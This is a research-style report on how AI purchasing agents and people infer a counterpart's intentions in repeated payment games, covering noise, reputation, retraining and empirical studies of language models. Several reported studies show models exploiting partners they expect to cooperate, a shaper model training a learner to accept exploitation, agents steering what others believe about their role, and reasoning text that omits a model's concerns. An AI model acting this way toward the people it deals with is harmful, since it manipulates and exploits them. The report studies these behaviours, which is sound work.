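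The inferring agent kept an advantage over Tit-for-Tat until the two converged at 25 percent noise. At 10 percent noise, both cooperated in about 70 percent of rounds. The advantage seems small, though. In the shorter runs used to tune the agents, the versions later chosen for the main experiment both scored 2.57 points a round at 10 percent noise. Mahadew and Shock also gave the inferring agent the true noise rate, which Tit-for-Tat could not use, so part of any advantage may come from that information.

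When two inferring agents played each other, they did well at low noise, but their cooperation collapsed as noise rose. Both cooperated in 80 percent of rounds at 5 percent noise, 60 percent at 10 percent noise, and only 25 percent at 15 percent noise. If both had always meant to cooperate, accidents would still have limited joint cooperation to 90, 81 and 72 percent of rounds. Agents that treated every move as intended declined gradually, and they did better than the inferring agents once noise passed the level at which the inferring agents collapsed.

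Another experiment varied the agents' initial assumptions about each other. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which both agents cooperated.

| Noise | Ceiling if both always intend to cooperate | No initial leaning | Expecting reciprocity | Expecting defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 79 | 87 | 89 |
| 10% | 81 | 62 | 80 | 71 |
| 15% | 72 | 26 | 71 | 14 |

Cooperation was still possible at 15 percent noise. Agents that began by expecting reciprocity cooperated almost as often as the noise allowed, while agents that could infer just as well but lacked that expectation mostly failed to cooperate.

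### Why accurate inference can produce a spiral

Suppose the pump maker's agent sees an unlucky run of late payments, wrongly concludes that the valve maker has turned hostile, and withholds a payment. The valve maker's agent correctly infers that this was deliberate and withholds a payment in return, which the pump maker's agent also correctly takes as deliberate. Only the first inference was wrong, but each correct one after it gives the agents a reason to keep withholding payments.

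The agents also learn from the feud, treating each deliberate retaliation as evidence that the other side is liable to turn hostile after a period of cooperation. This lowers p and makes them less likely to excuse the next accident. After 500 rounds, the agents' average p following mutual cooperation was 0.954 at 5 percent noise, 0.907 at 10 percent and 0.761 at 15 percent. The one-step rule requires 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so the agents barely met it at the two lower noise levels and clearly missed it at 15 percent.

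Mahadew and Shock conclude that the collapse in cooperation doesn't come from mistaking accidents for hostility. Their formula allows two defections in five rounds at all three noise levels, and at 15 percent noise a cooperative opponent would stay within that limit 97 percent of the time. But the learned probability that an opponent's intentions stay cooperative for five rounds drops from 79 percent at the lowest noise level to 26 percent at the highest. These probabilities closely match the observed cooperation rates, although they caution that three data points can't establish the relationship.

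Tit-for-Tat doesn't set off this spiral because it has no beliefs to change. It responds to a mistaken retaliation with one defection and returns to cooperation as soon as the other agent does, so that agent keeps seeing evidence that its partner is willing to cooperate.

An agent can know that a move was deliberate and still misjudge why the other side made it. In this model, the agent predicts its opponent's next intention from what both sides last *intended*, while the opponent reacts to what they actually *did*. If the agent's own payment accidentally fails and the opponent retaliates, the agent records that its opponent turned hostile after mutual cooperation. A contrite agent would remember its own accident and expect the retaliation.

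Slower learning also helps. In tuning runs with 10 percent noise, both agents cooperated 74 percent of the time when they revised their model of the opponent every 50 rounds, compared with 17 percent when they revised it every 5 rounds. But a slow learner takes longer to notice a real change in a rival's policy.

### Punishing when nobody cheated

A rival that has earned complete trust can also exploit an agent that retaliates only when it believes a defection was deliberate. As p approaches 1, the formula leads the agent to treat every late payment as a mistake, so the rival can defect without retaliation. For this reason, economists who study cartels arrived at a different rule.

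*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit their output but can see only the market price, not what the others produce. The price falls if someone cheats, but also if demand is weak. The firms keep to the agreement while the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below the threshold, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then resume the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes all of these price wars, and every firm knows this. They still have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

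The same logic works in a version of the payment game where the two agents see only a shared monthly report. The report shows a shortfall in 10 percent of months when both tried to pay and in 90 percent of months when one withheld. The payoffs in the original table are now averages, and d = 0.9. After a shortfall, both agents withhold for a set number of months and then try to pay again.

| Punishment after a shortfall | Does cooperating pay? | Expected total for each agent |
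|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| One month | No | – |
| Two months | Yes | 27.1 |
| Permanent | Yes | 20.5 |

Two months of punishment are just enough to deter cheating. Each agent then loses about 3 of the 30 points it would get if neither ever needed to punish, and it loses more than three times as much if punishment is permanent. An agent following a policy that deters both sides from cheating may withhold payment from an innocent partner, and a firm that saw its agent do this might wrongly think it had misjudged the evidence.

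### When each side sees different evidence

The cartel can coordinate its punishment because every firm sees the same price. Economists call this imperfect public monitoring. Under private monitoring, each player gets its own signal and can't see the other's. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player privately receives a good or bad signal about the other's move.

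Suppose the valve maker pays on time but the pump maker's bank posts the payment late. The valve maker's agent doesn't know this, so if the pump maker retaliates, the valve maker sees an unprovoked defection. The pump maker can foresee this, so if it is confident that the valve maker cooperates, it will conclude that the late posting was an error and that retaliating would only start a feud. It therefore has good reason to overlook the late payment, but if agents always do so, nothing deters cheating. A shared signal avoids this problem because each agent knows that the other is about to withhold, which makes withholding its own best reply.

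*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) says that economists took so long to prove a general folk theorem for private monitoring mainly because the players lack a common signal. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Kandori and Matsushima proved one in 1998 for players who can communicate, and Mailath and Morris proved one in 2002 for private signals that nearly always agree. Sugaya later proved one that requires no communication. These theorems establish that cooperative equilibria exist, but they don't give a purchasing agent a policy it could use.

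One technique is to make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever the other player has seen, so that neither has to guess what the other saw. Economists call the result a belief-free equilibrium. Its weakness is that an indifferent player loses nothing by deviating. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) instead has players send public messages after seeing their private signals, and proves a folk theorem in which players strictly prefer to follow the equilibrium.

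### What notice, logs and delay would change

Advance notice of a fault raises the noise rate that a counterpart should assume for that month. Suppose the pump maker is 80 percent sure that the valve maker intends to pay. At 10 percent noise, the chance that a late payment was an accident is 31 percent. If a warning of a bank outage raises the noise rate to 40 percent, that chance rises to 73 percent and the pump maker can forgive. The warning is useful only if it comes more often before real faults than before deliberate defections. A hostile agent could announce an outage whenever it planned to withhold payment, so a notice from the bank is stronger evidence than one from the agent.

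Shared logs could turn private monitoring into public monitoring, since both firms would know when a punishment should start and end. But a log of completed payments would not prevent the collapse that Mahadew and Shock found, because their agents already see the same moves. The log would also have to record the payment orders each agent issued, to distinguish a failed payment from one nobody ordered. If such a log cut false shortfalls in the monthly report from 10 percent to 2 percent, the expected total would rise from 27.1 to 29.3, but the agents would still need the two-month punishment. In large groups, a log that reports only totals may not be enough. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that if the signals reveal very little about any one player's move, players can sustain little more in a repeated game than the equilibria of a single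 round.

Delaying retaliation makes a rival less likely to punish an accident. Tit-for-Two-Tats, which *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes as a more tolerant version of Tit-for-Tat, retaliates only after two defections in a row. At 5 percent noise, the chance that two given payments in a row both misfire is only 1 in 400. But a rival that defects every other month never triggers retaliation and earns 40.5 points at d = 0.9, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

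An agent can limit how often a rival passes off deliberate defections as mistakes by counting defections over a longer period. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proposes a strategy that keeps cooperating while the number of unprovoked defections is less than two standard deviations above what noise predicts. With 10 percent noise and 100 rounds, noise predicts 10 defections with a standard deviation of 3, so the agent tolerates up to 15. A rival could hide about five deliberate defections, or 5 percent of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it could hide about 60, or 0.6 percent.

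People seem to delay retaliation without being told to. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them with a one-in-eight chance that a move would be reversed. When cooperation could be an equilibrium at that error rate, participants cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection. In comparable games without reversals, some of them from earlier experiments, they did so in 13 to 42 percent. The successful strategies overlooked the first defection, and many of them returned to cooperation after punishing a partner.

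These participants knew the exact error rate, as did Mahadew and Shock's agents. A firm dealing with an unfamiliar agent would have to estimate the rate, and a rival benefits if the estimate is too high. If the pump maker expects 10 percent of payments to fail by accident and only 2 percent do, the valve maker can deliberately withhold about 8 percent of its payments and still appear to be cooperating.

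## How well do language models and people judge a hidden opponent?

So far the pump maker's agent has judged its rival by listing the possible policies and updating their probabilities with Bayes' rule. In practice, the player judging a rival is a language model or a person, and neither reliably works this way. To test how well such players judge an opponent, experimenters can write the opponent's policy, hide it from the player, and check the player's judgment against it.

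### Naming the policy behind the moves

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a study led from Columbia University, covers 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the payment game. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, played 50 games against each of five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, Grim trigger, and cooperate at random half the time. The prompt included the payoffs, the moves of the last ten rounds and a stated 70 percent chance of another round, but not the opponent's strategy. Despite the stated chance, every game ran for 30 rounds.

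A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The researchers cut this text off after each sentence and asked the model, in two multiple-choice questions, which of the five opponents it faced and whether it would cooperate. They treated the probabilities it gave to the answer letters as its belief about the opponent and its intended move at that point. The table compares these probabilities before the first sentence and after the last.

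| Opponent | Right opponent, before reasoning | Right opponent, after | Best move, before reasoning | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning before answering made the model far better at recognising an unconditional cooperator. Against Tit-for-Tat, it hardly improved identification, and it halved the probability that the model would make the best move, which is to cooperate.

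The high scores for the best move against the random opponent and Grim trigger reflect the model's tendency to defect under uncertainty, not good judgement. Constant defection is the best reply to a random opponent, and to Grim trigger once it has started defecting. The model's probability of defecting against Grim trigger already averaged 63 percent in the first ten rounds, so its best moves there were mostly defections made after it had already triggered retaliation.

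Within a chain of thought, the model's belief about its opponent usually changes before its intended action does. For all five opponents, shifts in the belief reading predicted later shifts in the action reading better than the reverse. The belief typically settled 29 percent of the way through the text against an unconditional defector, but only at 88 percent against Tit-for-Tat. The intended move settled near the end against every opponent. Against Tit-for-Tat, this leaves the model little text in which to work out what its final belief implies.

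In 94.6 percent of the Tit-for-Tat rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, the right answer had appeared earlier in its chain of thought. In one example from round 10, the probability of Tit-for-Tat twice rose to nearly 1 and then fell sharply. It then stayed at 1 from about the 50th sentence to the 67th, where the model went back to one of its own earlier defections in the record. Eight sentences later, the probability of Tit-for-Tat was close to zero and the probability of defecting was rising.

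A belief that swings this widely will probably pass through several of the five answers. The 94.6 percent figure is therefore better evidence that the belief is unstable than that the model inferred the right answer and then abandoned it. Despite this instability, the model wrote fewer sentences expressing confusion as games went on, whether or not its belief was right.

### Why Tit-for-Tat looks like a defector

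The most common mistake was identifying Tit-for-Tat as always defect. Tit-for-Tat copies its opponent's last move, so much of the defection in the record is a response to the model's own moves. As mutual defections filled the ten-round record, the average probability the model gave to the right answer fell from 56 percent in the first ten rounds to 43 percent in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 percent.

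Some of these errors come from limited evidence rather than poor inference. After ten straight rounds of mutual defection, the record available to the model looks the same whether the opponent is playing Tit-for-Tat, always defect, or a Grim trigger strategy that has already switched to defection. The model could still avoid being certain about which one it faces.

Suppose the model gave each of the three strategies a probability of one third. It could test the opponent by cooperating for two rounds and continuing only if the opponent cooperated too. With a 70 percent chance of another round, this test gains 3.7 points against Tit-for-Tat and loses 1.7 against either of the others, for an average gain of about 0.1. A model that treats always defect as certain will miss this small gain because it won't try the test.

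In one case, the model used its judgment of the opponent effectively, by exploiting an unconditional cooperator. Its average probability for the right answer reached 98 percent in rounds 11 to 20, and its probability of defecting rose from 60 percent in the first ten rounds to 98 percent in the last ten. The round of exploitation described at the start of the report was therefore typical of this model, though larger models may behave differently.

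### Predicting an opponent that adapts

A larger model has trouble with a different kind of opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and several smaller models in a game of hide-and-seek where each player picks one of two places. If they pick the same place, the seeker gains a point and the hider loses one. Otherwise, the reverse happens. The main opponents are programs that estimate where the other player will go next and update that estimate after every round. Some also model how the other player learns. The researchers can read each program's estimate directly, so they can check a model's guesses against it.

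In one test, GPT-5.4 faced 54 decisions taken from six recorded matches. It chose the best action 66.7 percent of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3 percent of the time when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual belief. It also chose much better with true beliefs than with shuffled ones, so the improvement came from the content of the belief, not from having an extra number in the prompt.

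In a separate test, GPT-5.4 estimated the opponent's belief at 216 points across 24 matches. Its typical error (the root mean square) was about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 for answering "50 percent" every time. Requiring GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's belief as well as forecast the opponent's move did not reliably improve the forecast.

The jump to 96.3 percent doesn't require much sophistication, since a hider who knows that the seeker expects it on the left only has to go right. The comparison shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief about its opponent but has trouble forming one from the record.

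Winning also doesn't prove good judgement. In a game with two choices, a player should make the same move whether its forecast is 51 percent or 95 percent. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. This raised its scores in both roles against a program that models how others learn, but its belief reports were still less accurate than a constant guess.

Hide-and-seek is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Neither can gain by cooperating, so the game tests prediction rather than trust. It also reveals more about an opponent than an unbroken record of on-time payments does, because the opponent has to react to something in every round.

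*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for language models. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs that 411 people had faced in an earlier study. The strongest models won more often than people did and beat more complex opponents.

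Wang and colleagues used an AI system to search for short computer programs that predict each player's moves. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks the opponent in more detail than the best program for people. The researchers caution that a program can predict behaviour well without matching the process that produces it.

The two studies can both be right. The rock-paper-scissors opponents follow regular patterns that a player can track and exploit, and 300 rounds leave plenty of time to find one. Xie and colleagues set the harder task of inferring what an opponent that keeps learning currently believes. They scored the inferred belief, whereas Wang and colleagues scored wins. A purchasing agent might therefore be good at spotting that a supplier pays late every third month but poor at judging what the supplier expects of it.

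### Do written rationales show real inference?

Language models can also explain their moves, and these explanations contain many theories about the opponent. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, again using the payment game's payoffs. Models from OpenAI and Google, and in one tournament Anthropic, played against each other and against standard policies such as Tit-for-Tat. The models wrote a short rationale before every move, nearly 32,000 in total.

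Two language models then labelled a tenth of the rationales. About three quarters of the rationales they agreed on contained opponent modelling. They disagreed on about 13 percent, largely because one looked for an explicit hypothesis, such as that the opponent seems to be playing Tit-for-Tat, while the other accepted any reasoning from past moves, such as cooperating because the opponent has cooperated. The second kind of reasoning needs no theory of the opponent, since a program that plays Tit-for-Tat could print the same explanation.

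Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales produce the decisions. Their most persuasive evidence is a miscalculation by Gemini 2.5 Flash in a tournament where each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last. The model defected almost every time, but in one rationale it calculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33, concluded that cooperation was worth trying, and then cooperated. We would expect this if the move followed from the reasoning, but it is a single case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might also produce a number that justifies cooperating.

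The other evidence is correlational. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's model retaliated 76 percent of the time when it discussed the opponent and never when it didn't. But repeated defection gives a model both something to write about and a reason to retaliate, so discussion and retaliation would be correlated even if the discussion had no effect.

Even a correct inference may not change a model's move. In one rationale that Payne and Alloui-Cros single out for praise, Gemini identified that its opponent alternated between cooperating and defecting, and correctly predicted a defection next. It then wrote that defecting would score more points whatever the opponent did. Defection is the best reply to any opponent whose moves don't depend on one's own, so Gemini didn't need to identify the alternation to choose it.

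The models also seem to have thought less about their opponents after a defection. Gemini's rationales contained opponent modelling 79 percent of the time after the opponent cooperated and 70 percent after it defected. One would expect the reverse from a player trying to work out what a defection meant. For OpenAI's model the drop was only from 87 to 85 percent, which could easily be chance.

One of the standard players was a short program that infers its opponent's strategy. It assigns probabilities to Tit-for-Tat, Grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays the best reply to the most likely one. After each phase of a tournament, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. In the tournament with stronger models and a 10 percent chance of a match ending after each round, the program went from two copies to seven in a population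 of 24, while GPT-4o-mini went from two to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. The models wrote about their opponents' strategies but did not do better than this simple calculation. However, the program had an advantage because some of its opponents used strategies on its list, each tournament ran only once, and these models are now old.

Changing a model's chain of thought is a better test of whether it influences the model's decision than reading it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* deleted single sentences from the chain of thought and measured how far the model's later predictions shifted. Some deletions had large effects, including the deletion of a sentence that summed up the opponent's record, so parts of the text do seem to influence the decision. The text is still incomplete, since the model's internal activations contained signs of concern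 about exploitation that it never wrote down.

Rationales can therefore affect a model's move without being accurate. The DeepSeek model's reasoning often led it away from the right opponent, and GPT-5.4's stated beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. If the pump maker could read the other agent's rationales, it would learn something about that agent's likely next move, but much less about whether the agent had judged the pump maker correctly.

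### Trusting a partner and defecting anyway

An agent that correctly expects cooperation may still defect. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* reports expectations and choices separately. Models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. Before each new round, they rated how likely the partner was to cooperate. They were told the partner's supposed reputation and shown a picture of its facial expression after each outcome.

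The table shows the last round against partners that played a generous strategy and showed cooperative expressions. Expectations run from 0 (certain to defect) to 1 (certain to cooperate), and each cell covers ten games.

| Partner's reputation | GPT-5.2 expected | GPT-5.2 cooperated | Claude 4.6 expected | Claude 4.6 cooperated | Gemini 3 expected | Gemini 3 cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
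| Good | 0.88 | 0 of 10 | 0.98 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Unknown | 0.74 | 0 of 10 | 0.96 | 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 8 of 10 |
| Bad | 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 0.89 | 10 of 10 | 0.81 | 5 of 10 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 both expected a partner with a good reputation to cooperate, but they responded in opposite ways. The partner can't retaliate after the last round. In this study, defecting in that round earns two more points than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and one more if it defects. A model that only maximises points therefore has more reason to defect when it expects the partner to cooperate.

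Reputation also had a lasting effect on GPT-5.2's predictions. Partners with good and bad reputations followed the same generous script, but after 19 rounds GPT-5.2 predicted far less cooperation from those with bad reputations. This may have been reasonable, because GPT-5.2 played more guardedly with those partners, which changed the record of play, and because a competitive player might defect at the end.

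Across the three models, the partner's facial expressions also clearly changed how much cooperation the models expected, but had no significant overall effect on how much the models themselves cooperated. Someone who saw only the moves could conclude that the expressions had not affected the models.

### What people expect from a language model

The little direct evidence suggests that people expect AI opponents to be rational and cooperative. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a beauty contest game for money. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. Tied players split the prize.

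The best choice depends on what the others will do. If they choose at random, the average will be around 50 and a good guess is in the low 30s or below. If they can work that out, a player should guess lower, and if everyone follows this reasoning to its end, they all choose zero. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason well.

Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half the students chose a lower number against the models, and most of the drop in the average came from students who switched to zero. Those students were mainly ones who had done well on separate tests of strategic reasoning. Students who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, the models' tendency to cooperate.

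The students overestimated these particular models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, which shows no strategic reasoning. Any lower number wins against two players who choose 50, so the mistake did not hurt the students' results. A player can also win hide-and-seek with a wrong belief about the opponent.

The experiment ran in April 2024 with models that were already old, so students today might expect something different. The experiment also provides little evidence about trust. The researchers did not ask students for numerical predictions of what the models would choose, so the evidence on beliefs comes from the students' choices and explanations. And a student who expects the models to cooperate in a beauty contest doesn't risk a loss by relying on them, the way the pump maker does when it pays on time.

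### When people know that the partner is a machine

Two earlier lines of research, neither of which used a language model, put people in games where they could lose by trusting. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot that ran a learning algorithm. The experimenters told some participants truthfully which kind of partner they had and told others the opposite, so they could separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner played.

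The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage. Participants who knew or thought they were playing a bot remained biased against it even as it continued to show a cooperative attitude.

Participants might cooperate less because they fear the bot will defect or because they are confident it will tolerate their defection. Experimenters can't tell which from the participants' moves alone, so they also need to know what participants expect the bot to do.

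*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected as much cooperation from an AI as from a person but cooperated less with the AI, so distrust can't explain the difference. The nine experiments used simple one-shot games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which participants had no retaliation to fear. The result therefore shows how people treat a machine when they can exploit it safely.

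This willingness to exploit machines is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that American participants exploited artificial partners more than human ones, while Japanese participants treated the two much alike. People may also be less willing to exploit language models. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, which used a repeated game, participants who could chat with GPT-5.2 about each round most often cooperated unconditionally. Neither experiment directly replicates the 2019 test of disclosure.

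In the payment game, the same expectation can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a player plays once, expects the partner to cooperate with probability 0.8, and feels guilt equivalent to losing g points after exploiting a cooperator. Cooperating earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points. Defecting earns 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 4.2 points, less 0.8g for the expected guilt. Cooperating is better if g is more than 2.25. A player who expects a person and a machine each to cooperate with probability 0.8, but whose g is 3 for the person and 1.5 for the machine, will cooperate with the person and defect against the machine.

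If a person thinks the machine will cooperate with probability p, they need guilt of 1 + 1/p points to cooperate themselves. Evidence that the machine is friendly can therefore change the choice of someone with 3 points of guilt, because raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the requirement from 3.5 to 2.25. It can't change the choice of someone with 1.5 points, because the requirement is 2 even when they are certain the machine will cooperate. To get cooperation from that person, the machine's owner needs a repeated relationship and an agent that people expect to retaliate.

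## Does a good record still count after the agent is retrained?

People and language models both judge an agent partly by its past behavior. Game theorists define the resulting reputation as the probability others assign to the agent being a certain type, such as a Tit-for-Tat player. A reputation is useful only while the agent's type stays the same. If the valve maker's agent gets a new model in June, the payments it made in March came from a policy it may no longer follow.

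### How a small doubt sustains cooperation

Suppose the two firms sign a contract for exactly 120 monthly invoices. Neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in the last month, so both defect. Both foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in month 119 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for much of such a game.

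Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this by giving one player a small doubt about the other. The pump maker believes that, with probability t, the valve maker can only play Tit-for-Tat, and that otherwise it maximises its payoff. If a payoff-maximising valve maker defects first, it reveals its type, and both sides then defect until the contract ends. A payoff-maximiser therefore imitates Tit-for-Tat while enough months remain.

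To apply their proof to the payment game, rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 2, and being exploited costs half a point. With n months left, a valve maker that breaks its record earns at most 2 in total. One that keeps it earns at least t(n − 2) − 4, because the pump maker has good reason to go on cooperating with a possible Tit-for-Tat player. Keeping the record is better whenever

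n > 2 + 6/t.

If t is 10 percent, the valve maker keeps to Tit-for-Tat while more than 62 months remain. If t is 1 percent, the threshold is 602 months, so cooperation isn't guaranteed at any point in a 120-month contract. These limits are cautious, so cooperation can last much longer than they imply.

While the valve maker imitates Tit-for-Tat, the pump maker learns nothing about its type, because both types act the same way. The pump maker still sees a 10 percent chance that the valve maker is a true Tit-for-Tat player. That is enough to keep the valve maker cooperating, since one defection would destroy its reputation. But the reputation has to be for reciprocity. Kreps and colleagues show that if the only doubt is whether one particular side enjoys mutual cooperation, both sides defect throughout. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*,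 tested the reputation model on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

### Why reputations wear out

In that model everyone sees every move. A reputation is harder to keep when accidents can hide a defection. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if everyone knew its type. The paper's main case is a long-lived player who meets a new partner each round and whose partners see only a noisy public signal of its past moves.

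Suppose a committed payer is late in 10 percent of months, always by accident, and an opportunist is late in 26 percent because it also sometimes withholds payment on purpose. If customers are 50 percent sure they face the committed payer, one late payment lowers that to 28 percent. If they are 99 percent sure, it falls only to 97 percent. The better the opportunist's reputation, the less it loses by withholding one payment, so it withholds more of them. Over time the late payments add up, and customers learn that they face the opportunist.

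A reputation can still greatly benefit a patient player in the early years. Cripps and colleagues suggest that for it to last, something has to keep renewing the uncertainty about the player's type, and they point to models in which the type changes at random. Replacing an AI agent's model renews uncertainty in a similar way.

### When nobody announces the update

Let L be the chance each month that the valve maker's policy is replaced without notice, and q the chance that a fresh policy is cooperative. If the pump maker believes with probability p that the current policy is cooperative, its belief about next month's policy is

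(1 − L)p + Lq.

The first term covers the case where the old policy survives, and the second the case where a new one replaces it. After n months without evidence, the belief is q + (p − q)(1 − L)ⁿ. With p = 0.95, q = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the belief falls to 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.349, or about 0.66, after ten months.

Even a pump maker certain that June's policy was cooperative would put the chance that July's is cooperative at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 percent, so no record could have raised the starting figure above that. This limit is useful because it means an agent always has some reputation to lose by paying late. In the example of the committed payer, a late payment lowers an agent's reputation by seven points at 95 percent, compared with two points at 99 percent.

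If uncooperative versions always defect, the next on-time payment restores full confidence in the current policy. The decay then matters only when trade pauses. But on-time payments contain no evidence about retaliation. Suppose every version pays on time, and half of the fresh ones would retaliate against a defection while the other half would not. The pump maker's belief that it faces a retaliator then falls from 95 to 66 percent in ten months, although every invoice has been paid. After 20 months it drops just below 5/9, the level at which exploiting a fixed policy became the better choice at d = 0.9. (Further updates would shift that threshold somewhat.)

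With a dated notice of each update, the pump maker would know which part of the record still applies. The table covers the case where the notices are reliable and no other evidence arrives.

| Months since last evidence | Belief without notices | Chance of no update so far | Belief if no update | Belief after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 66% | 35% | 95% | 50% |
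| 20 | 55% | 12% | 95% | 50% |

Notices help the pump maker make better decisions, although they don't make it more trusting on average. After ten months with notices, it has a 35 percent chance of being 95 percent sure and a 65 percent chance of being 50 percent sure, which averages 66 percent, the same as without notices. But if it ships large orders on credit only when it is at least 80 percent sure, notices let it continue until an update happens, whereas without them it has to stop after four months even if nothing has changed. The pump maker would also need a way to check which version is running, because a valve maker could leave an update out of its notices.

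After an update, the pump maker could start a new trial period with small orders. If a cooperative version always pays on time and an uncooperative one does so half the time, each on-time payment doubles the odds that the new version is cooperative. Starting from even odds, five on-time payments in a row raise the probability that it is cooperative to 97 percent. However, a version that can tell it is on trial has the same reason to behave well as the payoff-maximiser in the 120-month contract.

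The pump maker might also notice an update from the agent's moves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports that language models detect and respond to a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. They can do that only when the change affects the opponent's moves.

### When the counterpart does the training

An update arrives regardless of what the pump maker does, but when an agent trains on its own dealings during play, its counterpart's moves help determine its new policy. An agent with fixed weights can also react to the record, for example by paying late after being paid late, but it is still following the same policy.

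Opponent shaping means acting to steer how another agent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried it with two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. One copy, the learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game to raise its own payoff, and treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The other copy, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, to maximise its total payoff over all five. It could therefore learn which moves in one game made the learner a more profitable opponent in the next.

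When two ordinary learners played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round. When the shaper played a learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10, although the learner could have secured 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first sharply reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. It did about as well against learners that initially cooperated 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Giving an ordinary learner the extra history did not produce the effect alone.

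Training had led the learner to accept exploitation. A third firm that saw only the learner's moves would see almost unbroken cooperation and might mistake it for goodwill.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by both choosing a risky joint project, ordinary learners settled on the worse outcome in 90 percent of runs and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. The shaper also led the learner to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the experimenters had changed the shaper's rewards so that it gained most from mutual cooperation.

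These results come from one small model choosing between two single-word moves, with no conversation. The shaper also needs an opponent that keeps training on the games they play. If the valve maker's agent keeps the same weights between releases, a customer can't use this method, but can still manipulate the agent through the record it reads.

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, try to shape what others believe about an agent instead of how they learn. Their agents are not language models, and they play games with hidden roles. The agent estimates how observers would use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about its role after each of its actions. It looks several updates ahead and adjusts its policy towards actions that lead to beliefs under which it expects a high reward. Depending on the game, that may mean revealing or hiding its role.

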